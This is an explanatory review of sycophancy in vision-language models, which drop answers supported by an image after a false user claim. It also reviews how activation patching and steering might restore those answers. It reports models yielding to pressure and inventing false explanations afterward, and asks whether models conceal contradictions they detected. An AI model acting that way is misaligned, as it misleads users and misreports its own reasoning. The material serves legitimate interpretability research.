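# Activation patching and steering to restore image-consistent answers after false user claims

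## What happens when a user says something false about an image?

A vision-language model (VLM) is a language model that also takes images as input. People use VLMs to ask about photographs, charts, X-rays and video. Like text-only language models, VLMs often give up a correct answer and repeat a user's false claim, which researchers call sycophancy. With a VLM, the false claim can contradict an image in the input.

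Researchers have tried to undo the effect of a false claim by changing the model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. In activation patching, they replace some activations with those from another run, for example one without the false claim. In steering, they add a fixed vector to the activations. Restoring the correct answer with either method does not by itself prove that the model had perceived the image correctly and that the claim suppressed the answer. Judging that explanation requires some knowledge of how the model gets from an image to an answer.

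### A yellow banana and a false sentence

Li, Cheng and colleagues (2026) recorded a simple failure in *MLLMs Get It Right, Then Get It Wrong*. A photograph shows a yellow banana next to brown donuts on a white plate, but a short accompanying text says that the banana "appears brown, blending in with the other items on the table". When asked for the banana's main colour, LLaVA-1.6, an open model with 7 billion parameters, answered "brown". In this example, "yellow" is the image answer, which the photograph supports, and "brown" is the claim answer, which comes from the text.

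An image encoder, which is a separate network, first divides the photograph into patches and computes vectors for them. A small connecting network, the projector, then converts these into the kind of vectors the language model uses for words. These image tokens sit alongside the text tokens in the input sequence. Some VLMs work differently. According to *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026), Llama-3.2-Vision brings the image in through dedicated cross-attention layers, so an intervention written for LLaVA has to be applied at a different point in that model.

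The language model then processes the sequence in layers. Each layer adds to a running vector at every position, called the residual stream. Part of the addition comes from an MLP, a small network that works on one position at a time, and the rest comes from attention heads, which fetch information from earlier positions. Qwen3-VL-8B, a current open model from Alibaba, has 36 layers with 32 heads each, or 1,152 heads in total. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2026) traces a simple question through this model, relying on the fact that attention is the only component that moves information between tokens. The banana's colour starts out in the image tokens, so it can influence the answer only if some heads carry it to the answer position, which is the last position of the prompt, where the model produces its first word. Information from the word "brown" in the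 text also has to reach that position through attention heads.

The attention heads attend only to current and earlier positions, so if the image comes first in the prompt, the false sentence cannot change the activations at the image tokens. It can affect only how later positions use information from the image.

The information at the answer position also depends on the layer. Gandikota and colleagues used strips of panels, each with a letter inside a shape, and asked for the letter inside the star. In layers 15 to 21, a few heads at the word "star" identified the matching panel. Other heads passed its location to the answer position, where it stayed in layers 23 to 29. The vector there contained the letter only from layer 30 onward. When the researchers copied this vector from one run into another at layer 25, they transferred the location, and the second run took its letter from a different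 panel of its own image. When they copied it at layer 30 or later, the second run gave the first run's letter.

After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the answer position into a score for every word in its vocabulary. These scores are the logits, and the quantity that most experiments track is the margin:

$$m = \text{logit}(\text{yellow}) - \text{logit}(\text{brown})$$

A positive margin means that the model favours the image answer over the claim answer. Li and colleagues use the logarithm of the ratio of the two words' probabilities, which equals the difference between their logits. Each probability is $e^{\text{logit}}$ divided by the same sum over the whole vocabulary, so the sum cancels in the ratio. Because the margin compares only two candidates, a model with a positive margin can still give another answer if a third word has a higher logit than both.

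### Reading the layers in between

Two tools recur in this research. The logit lens applies the model's final scoring step to the residual stream at an earlier layer, as if the model had stopped there. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on recorded activations to predict a property, such as the colour of the object.

The lens and the probe measure different things. The lens shows which word the vector already favours, and it works poorly in early layers, where vectors may not yet be in a form that the final step can read. Its results also depend on how the word is written. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues, 2026) tracked six written forms of each colour word and took the best-scoring one, whereas earlier work had tracked two. A probe learns its own way of reading the vector and can find information that the model never uses,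 so its success shows only that the information is encoded.

Probe results also vary a good deal. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues probed early layers for an object's visible colour and scored above 0.86, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In *Uncertainty, Not Concealment*, Eldagla, ElShafei and Anter (2026) probed four open models for whether a chest X-ray matched the report beside it, and scored between 0.638 and 0.654. The second result is weak evidence that a model "knows" the report is wrong.

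Li and colleagues applied the lens to the banana example. The margin was positive through the early and middle layers and peaked around layer 15. In layers 19 to 21, "yellow" ranked first in the entire vocabulary. Then the margin turned negative, "brown" ranked first, and "yellow" fell to about tenth. Li and colleagues interpreted this as later layers overriding a correct visual answer, and built a decoding method that blends the earlier prediction back into the output.

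Bananas are usually yellow, however, and a language model given no image would probably answer "yellow" too, so the lead at layer 20 could come from the photograph, from this prior, or from both. The wider analysis has a related problem. Li and colleagues included only questions that a model answered correctly five times out of five with a truthful text, to make sure that the model could recognize the relevant content in the image. But the truthful text stated the answer, so a model could pass this test without using the image.

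### A user, a document or the model's own expectations

Testing whether a model answers from the image or from its prior expectations requires images that contradict those expectations. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues showed ten open models 493 pictures of objects in the wrong colour, such as a blue banana, and asked for the colour. The prompts contained no false claims, so the image competed with the model's own expectation. The expected colour scored higher quite often. In the final layer, the image answer outscored the expected one in 58% of cases for InternVL2 with 8 billion parameters, and in 96% for LLaVA-OneVision, a model of about the same size.

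A model may contradict an image in at least three situations. The wrong answer may come from the model's prior, as with the blue banana. It may come from a caption or document, as with the yellow banana, where the false sentence was part of a context passage and wasn't presented as the user's belief. Or it may come from the user, who asserts it with the question or pushes back after a correct reply. The benchmark *V-FAT* (2026) partly distinguishes these situations by separating bias from the training text from bias due to misleading prompts. Many tests mix them. For example, *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?* (Lai and Huang, 2026) pairs odd images with false text that repeats the common-sense answer.

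Results from cases where the image conflicts with the model's prior knowledge may not apply to cases where it conflicts with a user's false claim. When the conflict is with prior knowledge, the prompt contains no false sentence for an attention head to retrieve or a researcher to delete, so the comparison run has to use a different image or a different question. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) changes the question. It shows the same blue strawberry twice, with one prompt that directs the model to the picture and another that directs it to what it knows about strawberries. A patch that turns "red" into "blue" in this setup switches the model from its prior knowledge to the image, but this doesn't show whether the same patch would help against an insistent user.

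The gap between documents and users is narrower, and the best evidence on it comes from questions without images. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, gave GPT-5.6 and Claude 5 models factual questions with a false claim attached, and varied only who made the claim. An apparently credible source moved the models most, the user less, and a neutral third party least. It made little difference whether the models believed that the user would ever read the reply, which counts somewhat against the idea that they are trying to please the user. In open models, removing a tiny set of weights that supported deference to the user also made the models less responsive to corrections from reliable sources. Models thus seem to process claims from users and documents partly through the same mechanisms, but with different strength. A direction or set of heads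 found in one setting may well have some effect in the other, but probably not its full effect.

How well a model holds to its answer can depend on the kind of pushback it gets. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, replayed about 760,000 controlled exchanges with eleven frontier models. Some user lines asserted the opposite verdict, while others challenged the model without asserting one. The models' rankings under the two kinds of pushback were almost unrelated, so a model that holds out well against "it's brown" may still give in to "are you sure?".

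### How often models give in

Researchers count how often a false claim changes a model's answer by comparing a neutral run, which has only the image and the question, with a misled run, which adds the claim. *PENDULUM* (Rahman, Anwar and colleagues, 2025) adds a run with a true hint. It distinguishes dropping a right answer after a false hint from correcting a wrong answer after a true one. Both count as deference, but only the first is a fault. A model that ignored its users completely would never be misled by a false hint, but users couldn't correct its mistakes either.

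For video, *Spatiotemporal Sycophancy* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) measured the share of initially correct answers that became wrong after a user denied them. On 1,013 questions, the rate was 54.8% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro and 71.9% for the 235-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL. A system prompt that demanded answers grounded in the video lowered the rates to 8.7% and 64.0%. Without that prompt, Gemini's rate was 73.9% on multiple-choice questions and 36.1% on open ones. The models also invented support for their new answers, and such explanations don't show what happened inside the model. After one denial, Qwen3-VL attributed its earlier, correct reading to "low lighting and motion blur".

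Islam, Okuyama and colleagues (2026), in *Talked Out of the Truth*, ran a similar test on still images with five models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The user asserted a wrong answer in one of five ways: a bare statement, a personal belief, a confident conviction, an appeal to authority or an appeal to what others think. This pressure came either with the question or in a second turn, after the model had answered. The table gives the share of initially correct answers that the model changed to the user's wrong one.

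| Model | Bare statement, with the question | Bare statement, second turn | Mean of all five, with the question | Mean of all five, second turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 78.9% | 68.1% | 43.4% | 44.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60.4% | 60.4% | 40.1% | 51.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 30.8% | 40.3% | 17.0% | 23.6% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 66.8% | 58.4% | 59.6% | 54.5% |
| Grok 4.2 | 52.7% | 31.3% | 36.9% | 10.8% |

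The flat assertion, with no argument or authority behind it, did the most damage overall. Having already answered made Grok much steadier and Claude less steady, another sign that a claim inside the question and pushback after an answer are different tests.

The study's most alarming number may overstate how often a user's false claim overrides what Claude saw in an image. On yes/no questions about pathology images, Claude's reasoning gave way to the user in 95.7% of second-turn cases. But Claude had initially answered only 94 of those 150 questions (63%) correctly. If it guessed at even odds whenever it didn't know, it knew about a quarter of the answers, and more than half of its correct initial answers were lucky guesses rather than based on what it saw.

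The behaviour is not new, and models that reason step by step still show it. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Are More Easily Gaslighted Than You Think*, told OpenAI's o4-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash that their correct answers were wrong. Average accuracy fell by 25.6 to 28.8 points. By the measure used in the table, the models lost 35% to 42% of their correct answers.

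Figures for false documents are harder to compare. In tests by Li and colleagues, accuracy fell from 54.9% with a truthful text to 42.4% with a false one for LLaVA-1.6, and from 91.3% to 75.6% for Qwen3-VL-8B. The truthful text gave the answer away, so part of each drop comes from losing that help rather than from being misled. Eldagla and colleagues asked four models to label an X-ray as supporting a report, contradicting it or inconclusive. None of the models chose "contradicts" for a mismatched pair, although LLaVA-1.5 with 7 billion parameters failed to give a valid label in most cases.

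### Why the experiments use open models

Patching and steering require access to a model's activations while it runs. The companies behind Gemini, GPT and Claude sell access only to the output, and Tang and colleagues note that several of these services do not expose even the probabilities of individual tokens. An outside researcher cannot compute or change the margin of such a model. Studies of VLM internals therefore use models with public weights, mostly fairly small ones. Li and colleagues studied five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, Eldagla and colleagues studied four with 7 to 13 billion, and Nooralahzadeh and colleagues studied models with up to 72 billion. Tang and colleagues used only the replies of the 235-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL, even though its weights are public.

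Without access to a model's activations, the closest equivalent to patching is replacing its reasoning text. Islam and colleagues took questions on which a model had given in to all five kinds of pressure, replaced its reasoning with the reasoning it had produced without pressure, left the user's claim in place, and let the model finish. This restored 79.2% of the right answers on mathematical figures and 31.4% on the pathology images. The result also exposes a limit of the open-model experiments, most of which examine the first word of a short answer. A model that reasons for several paragraphs may go wrong long before the point where those experiments intervene.

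### What "brown" could mean

The model could arrive at "brown" in different ways. The image tokens may never have carried the banana's colour in usable form. In that case, the "yellow" of the neutral run was a guess from the model's prior, and an intervention that brings it back restores a guess. Alternatively, the image tokens may have carried the colour, but with the false sentence present, "yellow" never became the leading answer at the answer position. Or "yellow" may have become the leading answer there because of the image, and later layers reversed it. Strictly speaking, only the third case is suppression, meaning that the model had already formed an answer and it was then stopped.

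Nooralahzadeh and colleagues divide failures into perception and arbitration, and count every case where the model encodes the colour but doesn't answer with it as arbitration. Eldagla and colleagues instead distinguish a model that detects the contradiction and conceals it from one that never settles the matter. An internal trace of a mismatch, combined with an output that never mentions it, is consistent with either. The distinction affects the remedy, because an intervention can release a hidden answer only if the model has formed one. Whether the image conflicts with a user, a document or the model's priors, the evidence therefore has to distinguish between a model that failed to see, one that saw but failed to use what it saw, and one that formed the right answer and lost it.

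## How are activations from a neutral prompt patched into a misled run?

Suppose a model answers "yellow" when the prompt contains only the banana photograph and a question about its colour, and "brown" when the user adds "I think it's brown". To undo the change by activation patching, a researcher runs the model three times:

1. On the neutral prompt, recording the activations and the margin.
2. On the misled prompt, recording the margin.
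3. On the misled prompt again, but overwriting one activation with the one recorded at the same place in the neutral run. The remaining layers compute from the altered state, and the researcher reads the new margin at the answer position.

The weights and the misled prompt stay the same, so any difference between the last two margins comes from the transplanted activation.

### Scoring a patch

The restoration score is the share of the lost margin that the patch recovers:

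$$R = \frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{misled}}}{m_{\text{neutral}} - m_{\text{misled}}}$$

Suppose the margin is +4 in the neutral run and −2 in the misled run, so the false claim lowers it by 6 logits. A patch that raises the margin to +1 recovers 3 of those 6 logits, for a score of 0.5, and "yellow" again has the higher logit. If the patch raises the margin only to −0.5, it recovers 1.5 logits, for a score of 0.25, and "brown" still has the higher logit.

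The flip rate is the share of questions on which the patch changes the answer. In this example, the margin must rise by 2 of the 6 logits to reach zero, so the answer flips only if the restoration score is above one third. If the claim had pushed the margin only to −0.2, a score of 0.05 would be enough. Flip rates depend on how far below zero the false claim pushed the margin, so two experiments with the same average restoration score can have very different flip rates.

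Researchers also count flips differently. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* counts any change in the model's top answer, while *Believing Is Seeing* (Vankadaru and DuTell, 2026) counts a change in the sign of the margin. The choice matters because a patch can change a model's answer without producing the intended one. When Nooralahzadeh and colleagues replaced the activations at every position of the prompt, 96% to 100% of the outputs changed in some way, depending on the model, but only 60% to 84% switched from the image answer to the expected colour. For a user's false claim, the relevant count is how often the patch changes the top answer from the claim answer to the image answer.

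The restoration score can be very large when the claim barely moved the margin, because the denominator is then close to zero. Vankadaru and DuTell leave out items whose margin moved by less than 0.5 logits. In *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026) compute the score from the probability of the donor's answer and clip it to between 0 and 1.

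A probability also shows when a third word is the most likely answer, which a margin between two words can miss. In one of Salazar and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-VL with 4 billion parameters had to give a shape's position in a picture. After the patch, the right position ranked first among the four permitted answers every time, but the average score was only 0.08 because the model gave more probability to words outside the list, such as "center".

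### Choosing what to copy, and from where

A patch can replace the whole residual stream at a position, the output of one attention head, or the output of one MLP. Replacing the residual stream has a large effect but doesn't reveal which component was responsible. Replacing one head's output is more precise but can miss information that many heads share. *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction* (2026) reports low scores for each individual head in the image encoder on questions about the relative positions of objects, but patching whole layers showed that the encoder does pass on this information.

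The effects of restoring single components also can't simply be added together. *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* tested five models with questions about objects that were missing from the picture. On average, restoring a group of components together had about a third of the effect expected from adding up the sizes of their separate effects. These prompts contained no false claim, but the same overlap between components could make a repair in a misled run look easier or harder than it is.

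Token positions are hard to match because the misled prompt is longer than the neutral one, so the tenth token of one may not correspond to the tenth token of the other. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* avoids this problem by patching only the answer position, which every prompt has. Patching the question as well requires matching its words across the two prompts, and the words of the false claim have no counterpart in the neutral prompt. Adding a harmless sentence of equal length to the neutral prompt would align the positions, but that sentence might have its own effect on the model.

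Many experiments avoid the alignment problem by changing the image instead of the prompt. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues patched activations from a run on an image of a yellow banana into a run on an image of a blue one, with the same question in both. This patch transfers information about a different image. To match the problem of a misleading user, the two runs must use the same image and differ only in the prompt, so that the patch transfers a different way of handling that image.

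A patch can restore a good state or insert a bad one. *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* corrupts all the image tokens with enough random noise to reduce accuracy to chance, then restores one clean component at a time. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues instead inserted a bad state, using activations from a picture of a yellow banana to push the model from the correct "blue" to the expected "yellow". None of their 900 patched samples flipped the other way. They took this as a sign that the influence runs in one direction, but activations from a yellow banana could hardly have pushed the answer towards blue.

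Patching neutral activations into the misled run and patching misled activations into the neutral run can give different results for the same mechanism. Suppose a false claim acts through five heads, any one of which is enough to produce "brown". Copying one misled head into the neutral run would then flip the answer, but repairing one head in the misled run would do nothing, because the other four would still produce "brown". If "brown" needed all five heads, repairing one would restore the correct answer, but copying one into the neutral run would do nothing. A failed repair of a single component is therefore weak evidence that the component is irrelevant.

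### Why patching the image tokens does nothing

In most of these models, one set of activations cannot help at all. Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Unused*, note that most current VLMs put the image tokens before the question. With causal attention, each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions:

$$h_i^{(\ell+1)} = f_\ell\big(h_1^{(\ell)}, \dots, h_i^{(\ell)}\big)$$

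Here $h_i^{(\ell)}$ is the vector at position $i$ after layer $\ell$. Before the first layer, the vectors at the image positions depend only on the photograph, so they are identical in the neutral and misled runs. The formula implies that if they are identical after one layer, they are also identical after the next, so they are identical at every layer. Copying them from the neutral run into the misled run therefore changes nothing, and the restoration score is exactly zero.

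The same argument applies to any text before the claim. If the user writes "What colour is the banana? I think it's brown", the activations at the question tokens are also identical in both runs. Activations can differ only at the positions after the question: the claim, the markers that end the user's turn, and the answer position. If the claim comes before the question, the activations at the question tokens differ too, so there are more positions to patch.

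The best-known patching result has very limited relevance to misleading users. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues found that image tokens carried almost the whole effect of their patch, while patching only the text tokens flipped 0% to 2% of answers. They could get this result because their two runs used different images. When both runs use the same image with different prompts, patching the image tokens has no effect, so any repair has to come from the text and the answer position.

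The false sentence therefore cannot have removed the banana's colour from the image tokens, though those tokens may never have contained it.

The constraint also lets experimenters test their code. If a neutral-to-misled patch at the image tokens changes the margin by more than rounding error, either the code has a bug or the model doesn't have the assumed architecture. Vankadaru and DuTell ran a similar check by patching a run with its own activations, and got the original margin back exactly. *Pathological Truth Bias in Vision-Language Models*, a 2025 patching paper, also stresses controls and the choice of donor.

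### When text can change the image tokens

The derivation no longer holds if the text comes before the image, because the image tokens can then attend to the false sentence. This can happen when a user writes "here's my brown banana" and then attaches the photograph, or when a system puts a retrieved document before the image.

Song, Lepori and Pavlick (2026), in *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models*, showed that text placed before an image changes the model's representations of the image. They gave Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3 pictures of coloured shapes, preceded by a task such as naming the shape above the green square. A probe on a single shape's image tokens could classify whether the task referred to that shape. Its accuracy was near chance in the early layers and highest in the middle to late ones. Without a task before the image, accuracy stayed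 at chance in every layer, even when the preceding text described all the shapes.

The model also used this information. Song and colleagues computed the average difference between the image tokens of a shape when the task referred to it and when it did not. When they added this difference to the tokens of a blue cross, Qwen2.5-VL counted two green shapes where there was one. Such interventions changed about 60% of correct answers in the counting task and nearly all in two other tasks. Random directions of the same size changed fewer answers.

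Their prompts gave instructions and did not make false claims. The results show that text placed before the image can mark an object as relevant and strengthen the traces of its colour or shape, but they don't show that the word "brown" would make a yellow banana's tokens encode brown. Still, neutral and misled image tokens would differ when the text comes first, so patching them could have an effect. The image block has the same number of tokens in both prompts, so its tokens are easy to match, although the extra sentence shifts their positions.

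In some models, text can affect the image tokens even when the image comes first. InstructBLIP has a small network called a Q-Former between the image encoder and the language model. Vankadaru and DuTell note that the Q-Former takes the user's instruction as input when it produces the image tokens. If the false claim is part of that instruction, the image tokens may differ from those in the neutral run before they reach the language model's first layer.

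Two-way attention over the whole prompt would have the same consequence, because image tokens could attend to later words. PaliGemma, a Google model, is generally described as working this way. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* includes PaliGemma but patches only the answer position, so its results don't show whether the model's image tokens change with the prompt. Two-way attention among the image tokens alone, which Google's Gemma 3 uses, doesn't affect the argument because the image tokens still cannot attend to later text.

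In Llama-3.2-Vision, the 8 cross-attention layers fetch information from the image encoder's output. That output doesn't depend on the prompt, so replacing it with the neutral run's copy would change nothing. But the text positions can fetch different information from it in each run, so a useful patch has to go where the cross-attention layers write their results.

### Where image evidence reaches the answer position

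The image tokens usually can't be patched, so the main target is the answer position, and the remaining choice is which layer to patch. Vankadaru and DuTell provide the most detailed evidence on this, though they studied conflicts between an image and a model's prior rather than false user claims. In one example, a pirate has an eagle on his shoulder where the model would expect a parrot.

They made a grey copy of the picture, which removes part of its evidence and lowers the margin. Then they ran the model on the original picture and overwrote some of its activations with those from the grey copy. If this reproduced the drop in the margin, the overwritten activations must have carried the missing evidence. They divided the layers into eight bands and patched each band either at the image tokens or at the answer position. They call the result a band map.

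For LLaVA-1.5, which has 32 layers, they also patched the remaining prompt tokens, mostly the question. The table gives the share of the drop that each patch reproduced, averaged over 144 conflicts.

| Layers | Image tokens | Question tokens | Answer position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 4–7 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 8–11 | 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 12–15 | 0.93 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 16–19 | 0.79 | 0.13 | 0.32 |
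| 20–23 | 0.45 | 0.09 | 0.71 |
| 24–27 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.88 |
| 28–31 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.98 |

In the middle layers, the shares add up to more than 1 because the same evidence is available in more than one place while attention copies it.

The crossing depth is the depth at which the answer position overtakes the image tokens. Across eleven open models with eight different architectures, it ranged from 53% of the way through the network in Llama-3.2-Vision to 74% in Fuyu, which has no separate image encoder. The shift from the image tokens to the answer position was less clean in some models. In Emu3, for example, patching the image tokens in the last band still reproduced 38% of the drop.

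The crossing depth varies with the donor image and with how many layers are patched at once. When the donor was a blurred copy instead of a grey one, the crossing came earlier in all nine models tested, by 1 to 9 percentage points of depth. When the donor was a different picture of the same scene, it came 4 to 19 points later. Patching one layer at a time, instead of in coarse bands, put the crossing 3 to 7 points deeper. The crossing can therefore be located only roughly, somewhat past the middle of the model.

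Patching only the last position works in LLaVA-1.5, but in later layers than those Nooralahzadeh and colleagues chose. They found that it flipped 0% to 1% of answers and concluded that this standard method fails in VLMs. They had chosen their layers from the depth at which the logit lens begins to favour the image answer, which in LLaVA-1.5 is on average between layers 13 and 14. In Vankadaru and DuTell's layer-by-layer map of the same model, patching the answer position at that depth recovers only 3% or 4% of the effect, compared with 98% at layer 31.

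*Vision-Default, Prior-Override* supports this reading with a donor run that differs in its prompt. The study patched only the answer position. In its five models, most of the restoration built up over a span of 7 to 16 layers, starting at 52% to 76% of depth.

Neither experiment included a misleading user. There is some reason to expect a similar crossing with one, because Vankadaru and DuTell found nearly the same depth for pictures that agreed with the model's prior, which suggests that the conflict doesn't create the route. But a false claim adds a competing source of information at other positions, and the band map does not show when that information arrives.

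### Why a late patch carries over a finished answer

A crossing must occur at some depth because patching the image tokens at the very start determines everything the model later reads from the image, while patching the answer position at the very end replaces the vector from which the model computes its output. Only the depth of the crossing is an empirical finding.

Late patches score high almost automatically, because the logits depend only on the final vector at the answer position. If a researcher replaces that vector with the neutral run's, the output is the neutral run's output and the restoration score is 1, regardless of what the misled run had computed from the photograph.

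Vankadaru and DuTell tested patching with two pictures of the same scene, one with a usual object and one with an unusual object. They took cases in which the model correctly reported the unusual object and inserted activations from a run on the other picture. Patching the answer position in the last band reproduced 89% to 100% of the difference in margin in seven of eight architectures. Across all eight, it changed 82% to 97% of the correct answers to the usual object, although the picture in the prompt still showed the unusual one.

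A very early patch at the answer position has the opposite weakness. The neutral run's vector does not yet contain the colour, so the patch transfers little information, and the later layers read both the image and the false claim as before. The layers around the crossing are more interesting. There the neutral run's vector may contain partial evidence about the banana, or a tendency to attend to the image for its colour, and the remaining layers still have to compute the answer. Those layers can also still attend to the word "brown", so a patch that succeeds at this depth does so despite some further exposure to the claim. Even then, success does not show that the misled run had itself extracted the colour from the image, since the repair came from another run.

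### How the wording of a prompt changes the route

The best place to patch also depends on how visual information travels. Salazar and colleagues distinguish two routes: a direct route, where the answer position gets the information from the image tokens, and a text-mediated route, where the information passes from the image tokens to the question tokens and then to the answer position. Their donor prompts used the same question with a different image, again with no false claim.

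Qwen3-VL-4B used the direct route to name objects. Replacing the activations at all the question tokens, in every layer, left 97% of its answers on natural photographs consistent with the original image. For questions about the relative position of two objects, the same patch made 91% of the answers match the donor's image. For the position of a single object, the model used the direct route on simple drawings and mostly the text-mediated route on photographs.

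The wording of the prompt could also shift the route. When the prompt listed the possible answers, naming an object relied much more on the question tokens. Paraphrases that kept the same task and answer format made no such difference. The donor and the architecture also matter. Vankadaru and DuTell found that, with two pictures of the same scene, question tokens could carry at most 4% of the effect in Fuyu but up to 60% in Gemma 3.

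An experiment can also make the model use a pathway it does not normally use. Salazar and colleagues replaced the image with random noise and copied in the question-token activations from a run on the real photograph. The model then named the object correctly in 82% of cases, even though patching the same tokens had almost no effect when a real image was present. The question tokens had held enough information, but the model had been relying on the image tokens. Similarly, blocking attention from the answer position to the image tokens barely reduced accuracy, because the model could get the information through the text.

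This makes both failed and successful patches harder to interpret in a misled run. "I think it's brown" puts a candidate answer into the prompt, much as a list of choices does, so it might shift the model towards the text-mediated route. The experiments above did not test this. If the shift happens, the neutral and misled runs carry the banana's colour through different positions, and a patch at only one position could fail even though the colour is still available at another. A successful patch at the question tokens might restore "yellow" by a route that neither run was using.

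## How often does patching bring back the answer the image supports?

No published study appears to have copied activations from a VLM's neutral run into a misled run with the same image and question, where only the misled prompt contains a user's false claim. There is therefore no direct success rate to report. The closest experiments differ in the source of the activations, the kind of conflict or the intervention, and some use no images. Their rates range from almost zero to 96%, and a rate is hard to interpret without knowing the experiment's design.

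### Patching a rejection into a false agreement

The closest patching experiment on a VLM is in Yash Thube's *Pathological Truth Bias in Vision-Language Models*. Thube showed models an image with a statement that contradicted it, such as "The couch is above the teddy bear", and asked whether the statement was true or false. Nobody in the prompt claimed to believe the statement. LLaVA-1.5 7B accepted 78% of these statements, and Qwen-VL-Chat accepted 75%.

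In many of these errors, the model may not have had a correct answer to abandon. When Thube reversed a statement, for example by changing "left" to "right", LLaVA-1.5 changed its verdict in only 1.2% of cases and Qwen-VL-Chat in 3.1%. A model that gives the same verdict on a statement and its opposite is not using the image to choose between them. It may tend to answer "TRUE" regardless, in which case there is no correct judgement to restore.

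Thube paired two LLaVA-1.5 runs on the same image. In one, the model wrongly accepted an absurd statement, and in the other it rejected one. Thube then patched one component at a time, such as an attention head or an MLP, by copying its activations from the rejecting run into the accepting run. The verdict changed from "TRUE" to "FALSE" in about 23% of 420 trials. Each trial is a single patch, so this figure averages over useful and useless locations, but even the best locations repaired only a minority of examples.

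The 23% is hard to interpret because, unlike a neutral run, Thube's donor run already included a rejection of a false statement. The donor's activations could therefore encode the answer "FALSE" itself, and patching in that answer would correct the output even if the model had not determined where the couch was in either run.

Thube reports that the effects held up against three controls: patching a run with its own activations, using a random donor, and shuffling the donors among the examples. But the published comparison with random donors covers only CLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches an image. Thube gives no control flip rates for LLaVA-1.5. This is a serious gap because there are only two possible answers, so any patch that disturbs the model enough will turn some "TRUE" answers into "FALSE".

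The location Thube reports for the largest effects, "mid-to-late cross-attention layers", is also doubtful because LLaVA-1.5 has no such layers. It processes image tokens through ordinary self-attention. *What Do VLMs NOTICE?* (2024) distinguishes the cross-attention heads in BLIP, an older VLM, from the self-attention heads in LLaVA. Thube may mean self-attention heads that carry information from the image tokens to the text.

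Patching was most effective at layers 7 and 8, about a quarter of the way through the model's 32 layers, though Thube calls them late. Vankadaru and DuTell found almost no image evidence at the answer position in such early layers. The same image produced two verdicts, so the two prompts must have differed. If the layer numbers are right, the patch may therefore have changed how the model read the statement.

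### Removing a user's opinion from text-only models

Researchers have run the neutral-to-misled experiment on language models without images. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) used multiple-choice exam questions and added a user's wrong opinion, such as "I believe the right answer is B". Seven models agreed with the user in 63.7% of cases on average. The researchers then replaced activations in the opinion run with those from the plain run at a "critical layer", where the logit lens showed the largest difference between the two runs. They report that agreement in Llama-3.1-8B "dropped 36%", but don't specify whether the drop is relative or in percentage points. The reverse patch raised agreement to 47%.

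The critical layer in Llama-3.1-8B was layer 32, the last one, where patching just replaces the misled run's answer with the neutral run's. It therefore can't show where the opinion began to affect the model or whether the misled run could still have produced the right answer. The logit lens results are more informative, because they show that the correct answer never gained a strong lead in any layer when the opinion was present. It seems more likely that the correct answer failed to form than that later layers suppressed it.

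Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, avoided the problem by intervening earlier. They used science questions that Llama-3.1-8B answered correctly by default but got wrong after a user named a wrong option. One layer at a time, they copied the activations at the answer position from the run without the user's opinion into the run with it. The restoration score began to rise around layer 12, although the logit lens showed no answer at that position until after layer 16.

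As a control, the researchers wrote a third prompt that contained no opinion but swapped the letters of two options, so that the correct answer moved from D to B, for example. Patching the plain run into this one had no effect until layer 17, where the model retrieves its answer. The effect in layers 12 to 16 therefore depended on the user's opinion, and the patch was removing that opinion's influence before the model had chosen an answer.

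Chen and colleagues then patched individual heads. Replacing the outputs of four early heads at the answer position reduced agreement with the user from 100% to 13.5%. Agreement started at 100% because they kept only questions on which the user's opinion had changed the answer. Probes could decode the user's answer from these heads in the opinion run, but could not decode either answer well in the plain run. The donor activations therefore probably did not supply the correct answer, and later layers had to retrieve it in the opinion run, with the user's opinion still in the prompt.

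This is the best evidence that patching can do more than copy over a finished answer, but it has limits. The 13.5% figure covers only agreement with the user, so some of the other replies may have been a different wrong answer. In Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, the opinion signal was spread over more heads. The correct answer in these tests came from the model's general knowledge, whereas a VLM has to get it from the image.

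How well patching works may also depend on how the user disagrees. When the user rejected a correct answer and proposed another, 8 of the 10 most influential early heads were the same as in the original test, compared with 4 of 10 when the user only asked "Are you sure?" Several of the heads specific to "Are you sure?" encoded the model's original answer, and Chen and colleagues conclude that they suppress it. So a patch that works when the user proposes a specific wrong answer may leave the model just as vulnerable to "Are you sure?"

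A patch applied only to the prompt can also lose its effect during a longer reply. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) describes patching activations from a clean prompt into one that encouraged sycophancy, which left about 14% of cases uncorrected. The paper attributes these failures either to factual errors or to the model attending to the sycophantic text again once patching stopped and it began its reply. Experiments that score only the first word of an answer would miss failures of the second kind.

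### Removing a false premise about an image

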